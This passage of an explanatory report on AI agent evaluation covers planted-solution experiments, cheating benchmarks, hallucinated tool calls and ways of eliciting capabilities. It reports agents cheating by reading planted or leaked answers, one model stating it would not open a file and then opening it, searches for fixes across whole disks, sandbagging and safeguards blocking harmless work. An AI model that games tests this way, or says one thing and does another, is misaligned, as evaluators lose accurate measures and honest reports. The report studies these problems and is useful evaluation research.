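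Terminal-Bench provides much stronger evidence. If gpt-oss-120b had the same 37.1% chance of using the solution in every run, it should have used it at least once in ten runs on 99% of tasks. It did so on 66 of the 80 tasks (82.5%). On the other 14, it came across the solution at least once but never used it, whereas equal chances would predict about one such task.

The averages do not show what was different about those 14 tasks. The file may have appeared in a long list, or after the agent already had a plan. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that newer coding models mostly searched for leaked answers on hard tasks and rarely on easy ones. If gpt-oss-120b behaved similarly, it would have skipped the solution mainly on tasks where it needed it least, which would have lowered its score less than its attempt rate suggests.

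In either case, an average attempt rate poorly predicts the rate on any one task. On some tasks, ten runs will produce no attempts, even though an evaluator relying on the 37% average would expect at least one almost every time.

### Overlooking the solution or declining to cheat

Restraint could also explain the low attempt rate. An agent that finds a file called "solution.sh" may infer that it is supposed to do the work itself and leave the file alone. The same agent might readily use an equally helpful file that nobody would object to, such as the backup in the lost-record task.

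Engländer and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. For runs in which an agent saw the solution but did not use it, they had GLM-4.7 classify the agent's written reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. It found no suspicion of a trap in any run. For each combination of model and benchmark, at most 4.9% of these runs included a stated preference for the agent's own approach. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution.

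This is good evidence that the agents were not worried about a trap, but weaker evidence that they were not avoiding cheating, because "using this would be cheating" was not one of the five categories. In 45% of the relevant gpt-oss-120b runs on Terminal-Bench, the agent mentioned the solution and moved on without giving a reason. Written reasoning also does not always predict what an agent will do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command.

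The results of changing the file's name are more informative. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the planted file in 37.1% of runs when it was named "solution.sh" and in 37.5% when the researchers renamed it "README.md", a standard name for a file that introduces a project. An agent that was avoiding answers should have opened the neutrally named file more often. On SWE-Bench, a more explicit name did not raise the interaction rate, which was 8.4% for "SOLUTION.sh" and 7.0% for a file labeled in its name as the solution to this specific task, to be read first. The name made little difference, which is easier to explain if the agents paid little attention to it.

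The effects of prompts partly fit both explanations. An instruction to run the file shows the agent where the solution is and also permits its use, so the 95% interaction rate cannot distinguish between them. A milder prompt provides better evidence because it drew attention to what the agent had seen without saying that using a ready-made solution was acceptable. Just after gpt-oss-120b first saw the file, the researchers asked it to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and interaction rose from 37% to 53%.

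Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing restraint directly in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They gave three newer open models the same programming tasks with and without an instruction to construct the solution independently and not use sources such as later versions of the code. On one benchmark, agents with internet access tried to obtain the answer in 61% to 90% of runs without the instruction and 10% to 14% with it, so they could hold back when told to but usually did not by default.

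That is evidence against the assumption that agents generally treat a ready-made answer as forbidden, although the models tested in April may have been more likely to do so. Instructions also don't always have such a large effect. Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Telling the agents not to take the shortcuts barely reduced that rate.

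Agents also leave information unused when using it would clearly not be cheating, as with the results of their own experiments. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and a hidden fault. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they did so.

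Inattention only partly explains the failures in that study. The models could find the decisive result but often could not work out what it implied. When Gogleva and colleagues gave them a full record of the experiments, two possible faults and the result each fault predicted, the models chose the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. These experiments show that an agent can miss an opportunity even after seeing the relevant information and looking for its meaning. They do not confirm that agents overlook files containing the solution, since using such a file requires much less inference.

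Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar gap after changing an environment so that a previously successful approach would fail, for example by making a folder read-only. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 81% and 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Describing the change in the instructions, without saying what to do about it, recovered 72% of the lost performance on average across the models tested. Restraint is not a plausible explanation for this gap either.

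For the April models, overlooking the solution is the better explanation of most of the gap, mainly because of the file names and the missing acknowledgements. But a fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly. The evaluators would keep the planted file the same and give different groups of runs one of three prompts:

- the original instructions;
- the original instructions, plus a sentence saying that the folder contains files from earlier work;
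- the same sentence, plus permission to use anything in those files, including finished solutions.

If the second prompt greatly increased use of the file, agents had probably been overlooking it. If use increased only with the third, they had probably noticed the file but refrained from using it. The second prompt is necessary because giving permission also draws attention to the files. The phrase "finished solutions" might still draw some extra attention, so the evaluators should repeat the comparison with a file that is plainly legitimate to use, such as a backup.

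### Stronger models in late 2026

Many newer agents readily use planted answers. CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues developed at the Center for AI Safety, gives agents difficult assignments that they are clearly meant to do themselves. Most of its environments contain a clue that leads to an answer. In one, the agent must use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken, and the image's metadata contains a reference to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the reference is counted as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

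Averaged over ten categories of task, the cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1, 47% for GPT-6 Astra, 72% for GPT-6 Sol and 78% for Grok 4.7. These averages include one category that measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's views, not how often it cheats. Rates varied greatly between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of runs on mathematical research and in none on five other categories, while GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run on tedious calculations and in none on software engineering.

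Phan and colleagues also report that earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks even when they found an opportunity. Results from Cursor suggest a similar change between generations. Jain found that cutting off access to known fixes lowered SWE-Bench Pro scores by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 14 points for Opus 4.8. The increase was not universal, since OpenAI's models generally lost fewer points.

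These studies do not replicate the April experiments. CheatBench uses different tasks, and its main figures combine finding an opportunity with taking it, so a low rate is ambiguous in the same way as before. Claude Opus 5.5 may have declined the planted answers or missed some of them, and Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. But the high rates show that the near-zero use on AppWorld was not a general limitation of AI agents, so it would be unsafe to assume from gpt-oss-120b's behavior that a late-2026 model will leave an answer unused.

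Some of the evidence is accidental. In an experiment on how coding agents work together, researchers left reference solutions in folders next to the agents' own, and *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that agents read them in 77 runs.

Newer agents also look for answers when the environment contains none. Gui removed later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the project's history and sometimes across the whole disk. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, although it had looked up fixes in most of its runs in Cursor's test, where the web was available. The same model can evidently search for answers often in one environment and very rarely in another.

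Ludwig and colleagues also saw fruitless searches. On the DeepSWE benchmark, with internet access blocked and no instruction to work independently, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to obtain the answer in 57% of runs and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried in 74%, but neither ever succeeded.

### Actions that only seem possible

When an agent searches for an answer that is not there, it is responding to a false affordance. Agents also make what researchers usually call "hallucinated" tool calls, to tools that do not exist or do not work as the agent assumes.

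Hallucinated tool calls are common in coding. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs and found at least one such call in 43.9% of them, including 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs that contained any had 5.3 on average, compared with 3.1 in successful runs. The pattern also held for problems that agents solved only some of the time, so problem difficulty cannot fully explain it. This does not establish that the hallucinated calls caused the failures, because a run that is going badly may last longer and give the agent more chances to make them.

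Error rates per call are much lower than error rates per run. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) found hallucination in 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, a run of 20 calls at that rate would contain at least one hallucination about 85% of the time.

Agents make similar mistakes with software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that a program can download by name. In tests of leading 2026 models, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. Even the best model invented 605 different names in about 40,000 prompts. For models that run on a user's own computer, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) counted a higher share as hallucinated, 21.7% of 823 package suggestions. But only half of those, about 11% of all suggestions, were missing from the main Python package index. The other half existed but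 looked suspicious, such as "skimage", where the standard package is "scikit-image".

When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it normally gets an error and can try something else. But anyone can register an unused package name, and the same command will then install whatever that person uploaded. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that people had registered some of the names that models invent, at least one of them for malware. Installing such a package is a real affordance, but its effect may be very different from what the agent expects.

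More reasoning may not reduce these errors. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a test in which a model gets a question it can answer only with a particular tool, such as what time it is in a named town, but has no tools or only irrelevant ones. The paper reports that strengthening a model's reasoning makes it more likely to invent a tool. In the April experiments, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a real solution. An evaluator who increases reasoning to help an agent find more routes should therefore check whether the agent also pursues more routes that do not exist.

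The harm from a false affordance depends on what the agent does next. In the lost-record task, trying the useless repair command would do little harm if the agent then looked elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that models that coped badly with changed environments more often retried an approach that had already failed. Hallucination can also mislead the grader. *LiveMCPBench* used a model to judge success from the transcript alone, where an invented tool result may look like a real one. This grader caught 8 of 11 errors caused by hallucinations. The grader in the lost-record task would not be misled this way, because it checks the database itself.

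## How evaluators draw out actions that an agent misses

An agent that fails to restore the lost record in one run might restore it in another run, or with more time, a different prompt or a pointer to the backup folder. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts such improvements into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data. It compares them by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain.

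When an agent fails a test, ordering the methods by how much help the evaluators give is more useful, because a success with a lot of help is weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone.

| Method | What the evaluators supply | What it can raise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs | Another try | Only the chance of at least one success | Computing |
| Longer runs and more reasoning | Time to look around and recover from mistakes | All three rates | Computing, and more false leads |
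| Prompts to explore | A general reminder | Discovery and attempts | Some wasted steps |
| Better tools and scaffolds | Working methods, and sometimes new possible actions | All three rates | Engineering time |
| Hints | A fact about this task | Discovery, and attempts if the hint is an instruction | No evidence about the step supplied |
| A person choosing a step | A judgement | Attempts | Expert time |
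| Further training | Examples or rewards | All three rates | Data, computing, and doubt about what the agent could do before |

### More runs, more time and more reasoning

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become once anybody could download and modify it. This is the same model that later left many of Cohere's planted solutions unused. The researchers tested it partly on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to obtain a hidden string. From a curve fitted to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to reach a pass@k of 75%.

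Whether an attacker could realistically make 367 tries depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues think it may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who is privately searching public code for flaws. Needing that many tries would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network, where every failed try might raise an alarm.

Repeated runs also help only if somebody can recognise the successful one. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice biology questions several times and took the most common answer, which did not improve the score. A majority vote discards an answer that the model reaches in one run out of ten, so it is a poor way to bring out rare successes.

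Longer runs have become much more productive. In METR's 2024 tests of GPT-4 agents, performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular later tried far larger token budgets on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about a further 8% of the institute's tasks when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

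AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, reaching 55% would require 1.25 billion tokens.

At the 50-million limit, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive run cost less than $60. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. To decide when to stop, Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success should fall at first as longer runs produce more successes, then rise once the extra time mostly goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

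These results come from cyber tasks, and AISI notes that METR's work suggests they may not hold for all software engineering. They also don't show whether the extra tokens helped agents find new routes or finish ones they had already chosen. An agent may not even use all the time it has. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a study of agents with a budget for labelled data, reports that its agents used more labels as the budget grew, but a smaller share of those available.

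Evaluators sometimes keep the token limit low on purpose. AISI caps runs at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that capped runs understate what models can do.

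More reasoning at each step can also help, as it did on two of the three sets of tasks with planted solutions. Readers of published evaluations often cannot tell how much reasoning the model did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models that they examined disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

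Prompting an agent to explore takes little work and reveals only that exploring may be worthwhile. Evaluators have more often measured the effects of improving the scaffold, which takes more work.

In a 2024 study, METR compared the gains from elicitation with the gains from a newer model. It ran a series of agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a question using web searches. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions and use tools, and on about 30% afterward. METR found this increase comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

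METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the agent propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. With these changes, the score rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model already competently trained to act as an agent. But it still expected considerable room for improvement, because it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and lacked full access to the model.

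AISI later got a similar gain from a newer model. Its staff spent two weeks refining the instructions, command-line tool and design of an agent for cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the improvement at nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. For an evaluator with a fixed budget, using fewer tokens may be as valuable as the higher score.

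On the software benchmark SWE-bench, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds gave their largest advantage in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed by AISI's latest tests, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark was running out of hard tasks.

More recent evidence suggests that a specialised scaffold does not always beat a good general one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, each built around the company's own models, with METR's default scaffolds. One of the defaults, ReAct, does little more than let the model act, see the result and act again. Neither product gave a longer time horizon than the defaults for the models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

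A poor scaffold can still greatly lower a model's score. In METR's 2024 tests, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model scored from 20% to 80% on 89 command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. These findings are compatible if competent scaffolds now perform about equally well and bad ones remain common. An evaluator who sees a low score should therefore try a second scaffold before working for weeks to perfect the first.

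Giving an agent a tool does not ensure that the agent will use it. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on security challenges with a web browser available throughout. Even after this training, the model tried to browse only 26% of the time, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Prompting might have made the model try to browse more often, but the low rate of useful results suggests that its score would not have risen much.

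### Hints

A hint supplies a fact about the task. AISI varied how much it told agents in a task to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. In the easy version, the agent receives the database keys of the sequences it needs and only has to retrieve them, while in the hard version it has to work out which sequences it needs and how to get them. AISI reports that models can now retrieve sequences in the hard version too. They still struggle to complete the design, for example because they join the sequences in the wrong order, which better hints about where to look would not fix.

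In the OpenAI study, no model solved any of five simulated networks without hints, including o3, the company's stronger model. Some runs with hints succeeded, so at least part of the task was within the models' abilities despite the unaided score of zero. But Wallace and colleagues observed agents underusing the hints they received, so a hint does not guarantee that an agent will attempt an action. An explicit instruction is more likely to produce an attempt.

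### A person who supplies the missing step

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised a way to measure how much help an agent needs. They applied it to self-proliferation tasks, such as setting up an email account or installing a language model on a new server.

The evaluators first divided each task into milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones. If the agent failed a milestone in all ten unguided runs, a human expert stepped in. AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of these tests, follows the same procedure. At each step, the agent generates 16 possible actions, and the software lists them from most to least probable. The expert goes down the list and picks an action that makes progress.

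The agent pays for this help in bits. If the expert picks the action in position *i*, the charge is:

log₂(*i*(*i* + 1))

The first action on the list counts as 1 bit of help, the second as about 2.6, the fourth as about 4.3 and the sixteenth as about 8.1. The total over a run is meant to measure how far the agent is from succeeding alone, so an agent that needs 5 bits should be closer than one that needs 50.

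This gives the agent less help than a hint would, because the expert can only choose among actions the agent has proposed. Suppose the lost-record agent proposes opening the backup folder 5% of the time. The chance that this action appears at least once in 16 independent proposals is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If the agent proposes it only 1% of the time, the chance is about 15%. When the right action never appears, the evaluators learn that the agent has trouble proposing it, before any choice between actions.

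Evaluators can also convert the total into an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding without help, by multiplying 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) over all the steps. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with how often agents solved a set of multi-step tasks. The estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true rates.

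The lost-record task shows why. Suppose the agent has to list the server's contents, open the folder, read the backup and write the record to the database. The expert picks the first action on the list at three of these steps, but picks the fourth to open the folder. The formula counts a full bit, or a factor of ½, for each of the three steps, even if the agent never gets them wrong. The estimated chance of success is therefore ½ × ½ × ½ × 1/20, or about 0.6%. If the agent would in fact take those three steps correctly every time and open the folder in 5% of runs, its true chance is 5%, eight times the estimate.

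Højmark and colleagues found a different problem with milestones, which was that agents could reach the correct answer without following the prescribed sequence. The estimated success rates were accurate for nearly all the tasks if a run counted as successful only when the agent passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error on seven of ten tasks, and the estimates were again too low.

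The number of bits is therefore a poor basis for a probability, and Højmark and colleagues' results cast doubt on using it even to rank tasks. The record of where the expert had to intervene is more useful, because it distinguishes an agent that needs help only to open the folder from one that needs a little help throughout. The main drawback is the time the expert spends reading the proposed actions at every step.

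### Further training

Training can change what an agent notices, what it tries and how well it carries out a plan. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches to elicitation. One is to prompt a version of the model that does not refuse requests. This is convenient because developers can use the same version to test many capabilities. The other is to train the model on the specific dangerous task.

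A small amount of training is sometimes enough to bring out an ability that a model doesn't otherwise show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of tasks. Rewarding good answers often worked too, but less reliably. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons.

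In one of the more expensive studies, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might if they had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. For biology, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, gave it practice with a browser and trained it on specialist questions. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of open-ended questions, it went from refusing almost everything to scoring above the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

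For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model still did not solve the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to act as an agent, and a little more practice on security tasks did not fix these weaknesses.

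The results affected OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests before the release and concluded that the trained versions did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk. Testing only the unmodified model would have supported the decision much less, because anyone can train a downloadable model further and nobody can recall it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum, since they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training datasets.

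### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

In software security, finding a weakness and exploiting it are separate tasks. A flaw that nobody has found is a hidden affordance for an attacker. By pointing out such a flaw to an agent, evaluators can test how well the agent exploits it, even if the agent would have missed it.

The distinction mattered in a debate about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits flaws. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

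Several of these benchmarks give the model a description of the flaw it has to exploit. ExploitGym, for example, does this for 898 known flaws. Because the evaluators have already identified the flaws, the score mostly reflects what the model can do once a flaw has been found.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations were searching much harder than before. If the number of flaws found grew in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much would have produced the May figure without any improvement in the model.

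Other evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found one more flaw, of low severity. The company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw after someone has narrowed down where to look is easier than finding it.

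Epoch AI concluded that new models were clearly better than old ones at exploiting flaws, but not clearly better at finding them on a fixed budget. To properly compare how well they find flaws, an evaluator would give old and new models the same code, time and money, with no description of the flaws.

The two skills are partly linked. Mythos Preview seems to have raised fewer false alarms partly because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. An agent that gets better at using the opportunities it finds may also get better at telling real ones from false ones.

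### Whether help reveals an ability or adds one

An evaluator who supplies enough help can make almost any agent pass, so the obvious objection to elicitation is that such a success shows the evaluator's ability rather than the agent's.

Riegler and colleagues built a system to find flaws in a test program, using a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The system also contained handmade pattern detectors, a collection of prepared exploits and an automatic check for crashes. The complete system found all nine flaws they had planted. When they removed the handmade parts, the same model found none of the nine by the crash check and identified the right line of code for only two.

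The first result measures the whole system, so it doesn't establish that the small model could already find the flaws and only lacked the opportunity. The result is still relevant to risk, because an attacker could build the same system. Evaluators can avoid confusing the system's ability with the model's by testing the parts separately, as Riegler and colleagues did, and saying which combination produced each score.

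The contribution of training is harder to isolate because its effects are inside the model. A model that has a hidden ability and one that lacks it can match each other's scores both before and after training. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring how much the model had to learn during training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits. They train a model on a series of questions with known answers. Just before it learns from each answer, they record how much the answer "surprises" it, which is −log₂ of the probability it had assigned to that answer. After training, they measure the average surprise on new questions of the same kind. The excess description length is:

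EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*)

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at the *i*th training answer, *L* is the trained model's average surprise on new questions, and the sum is over all the training questions. It counts how many bits of useful, general information the model absorbed.

Suppose two models both start by guessing on four-option questions, so each correct answer carries 2 bits of surprise. Both train on 1,000 questions and end with an average of 0.1 bits. The first reaches that level after five questions, perhaps because it already knew the subject and only had to learn how to give its answers, so its EDL is about 5 × 1.9, or 9.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 questions, so its EDL is about 950 bits. The second model had about a hundred times more to learn, even though both have the same scores before and after training.

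*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out an existing ability. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

A related approach counts how many of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, must change to draw out a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full training, while 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. Since models have billions of parameters, changing so few probably leaves little room to teach a complex skill from scratch.

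These measures give a scale, but no natural point on it separates revealing a skill from adding one. They also depend on the training method, so evaluators can fairly compare two figures only if they trained both models the same way. EDL also gives little weight to rare situations. If a skill helps with only one question in a thousand, learning it hardly changes the average surprise, even if the model lacked the skill entirely before. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, which may matter only in unusual circumstances.

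Evaluators can also check whether the training transfers to other tasks. If an agent trained to restore records on one network can then restore them on networks with different folders and databases, it has done more than memorise a solution. If a few examples from one narrow area improve its work in many others, as happened with some password-locked models, it probably had most of the ability already.

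### Three hints about the backup folder

Donoway and colleagues developed their measure for training, but the idea of surprise also applies to hints. If the agent would have produced a hint's content on its own with probability *p*, the hint supplies −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a hint that the agent would probably have come up with anyway supplies little.

Suppose the evaluators consider three hints for the lost-record task:

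- a remark that the company may keep backups;
- the location of the backup folder;
- the location, along with a finished command that writes the record to the database.

Suppose also that the agent thinks of looking for backups in 25% of unaided runs and finds the right folder in 5%. Once it has the backup, an agent that knows this kind of database writes a valid command 90% of the time, while one that does not know it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

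| Hint | Bits supplied to an agent that knows the database | Bits supplied to an agent that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Backups may exist | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Location of the folder | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Location and finished command | 4.5 | 14.3 |

The first hint is close to a prompt to explore. If an agent restores the record after receiving this hint, it has found the folder, understood the backup and written the command, so it is reasonable to say the hint revealed an ability. The second hint reveals less because the agent no longer has to search.

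The third hint adds almost nothing for the first agent but a great deal for the second. The same hint can reveal an ability that one agent has and make up for one that another lacks. Both agents would pass, because both could copy the command. To tell them apart, the evaluators would have to withhold the command and see whether each agent can write it.

The number of bits in a hint also doesn't show what kind of help the agent received. A random four-digit code contains only about 13 bits, but if it unlocks the backup, even a highly skilled agent may be unable to proceed without it. The code gives the agent access but no knowledge of databases. Evaluators should therefore report a hint's content along with any estimate of its size.

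How much of this help a test should include depends on who would be there to give it. A criminal who has worked in IT could easily tell an agent where companies keep their backups, and might write the database command too. A test of what that person could do with the agent should include both, even if the agent lacks the skill to write the command. If the concern is an agent acting without human direction, nobody will be there to point out the folder, so evaluators need to know how often the agent finds it by itself.

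## When an agent notices an action and does not take it

An agent in the lost-record task could see the backup folder, work out that it probably contains the record, and still leave it closed. Safety training might have taught it to refuse requests that look harmful, and opening an unfamiliar folder of customer data might look harmful. Its instructions might forbid using the file server, or it might be trying to get a low score. The grader would record a zero in each case, just as it would for an agent that never noticed the folder.

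Evaluators have to rule out these causes before they can treat a low score as a lack of skill. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier Claude models in some conditions of SHADE-Arena, a test that has the model carry out a harmful side task. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the model had not refused and had almost certainly not failed on purpose, since it scored highly in other settings. He also complained that Anthropic did not explain its confidence that the lower score was real.

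### Refusals and safeguards

Refusals lower an agent's attempt rate but not its success rate when it attempts the task. Suppose an agent refuses a cyber task in 60% of runs and succeeds in half of the others. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. An agent that never refuses and succeeds in 20% of its attempts gets the same score, but the first agent would be much more useful to a criminal who found a way around its refusals. A refusal is not evidence of a hidden skill, because an agent can refuse a task it could not have done.

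Repeating the test helps only if the refusals vary between runs. If they do, and the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 20% of runs has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. But an agent can also average 20% success over a set of tasks by always refusing 60% of them and succeeding half the time on the rest. Ten runs per task would raise the share of tasks it solves at least once to about 40%, and more runs would not raise it above that.

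Developers therefore also test versions of a model trained not to refuse. These versions may differ from the released model in skill as well as willingness. For example, OpenAI also trained its non-refusing version of gpt-oss-120b on biology.

Many released models also have external safeguards, such as software that screens requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without these safeguards as standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations.

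The effect of safeguards is easier to isolate because developers can change them without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic assessed the model's overall risk by testing Mythos.

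Anthropic also published scores for both configurations, Fable and Mythos, in one table. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the safeguards block some harmless requests. If they lower scores by 5 points on ordinary command-line work, they would presumably lower them more on a test of hacking, where they are supposed to intervene.

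When a model has safeguards, another model may have produced some of its scored answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. A set of cyber tasks could trigger the safeguards much more often, and the score would then partly measure Opus 4.8.

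Evaluators can easily spot an agent that refuses a whole task, because it usually says so and stops. An agent that declines only one route is harder to spot. It might search the database, read the logs and try the repair command in good faith, but leave the backup folder alone because the files seem private. Its transcript would look much like that of an agent that had not noticed the folder.

### Rules and permissions

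Suppose the evaluators want to know how the agent manages without the backup. They could withdraw its permission to read the folder, or leave the permission and tell it not to use the file server. Withdrawing the permission imposes a physical constraint in Norman's sense, so it removes the affordance, at least for an agent that cannot get the permission back. The instruction only discourages the agent from using the affordance.

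If an agent obeys the instruction and scores zero, the score is not evidence that it was unable to use the backup. To find out, the evaluators would have to remove the instruction. They should do so if they are worried about misuse, because a criminal would not forbid the agent from using the most convenient route. A company that plans to rely on the instruction needs a different test, which keeps it in place and measures how often the agent disobeys.

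Instructions can also give information away. "Do not use the file server" reveals that there is a file server and suggests that it may contain something useful, so it might raise the discovery rate while lowering the attempt rate. If the evaluators later lift the rule by deleting the sentence, they also remove the hint, and an agent that still fails may not have looked for the server. A fairer comparison would replace the rule with a neutral sentence that mentions the file server.

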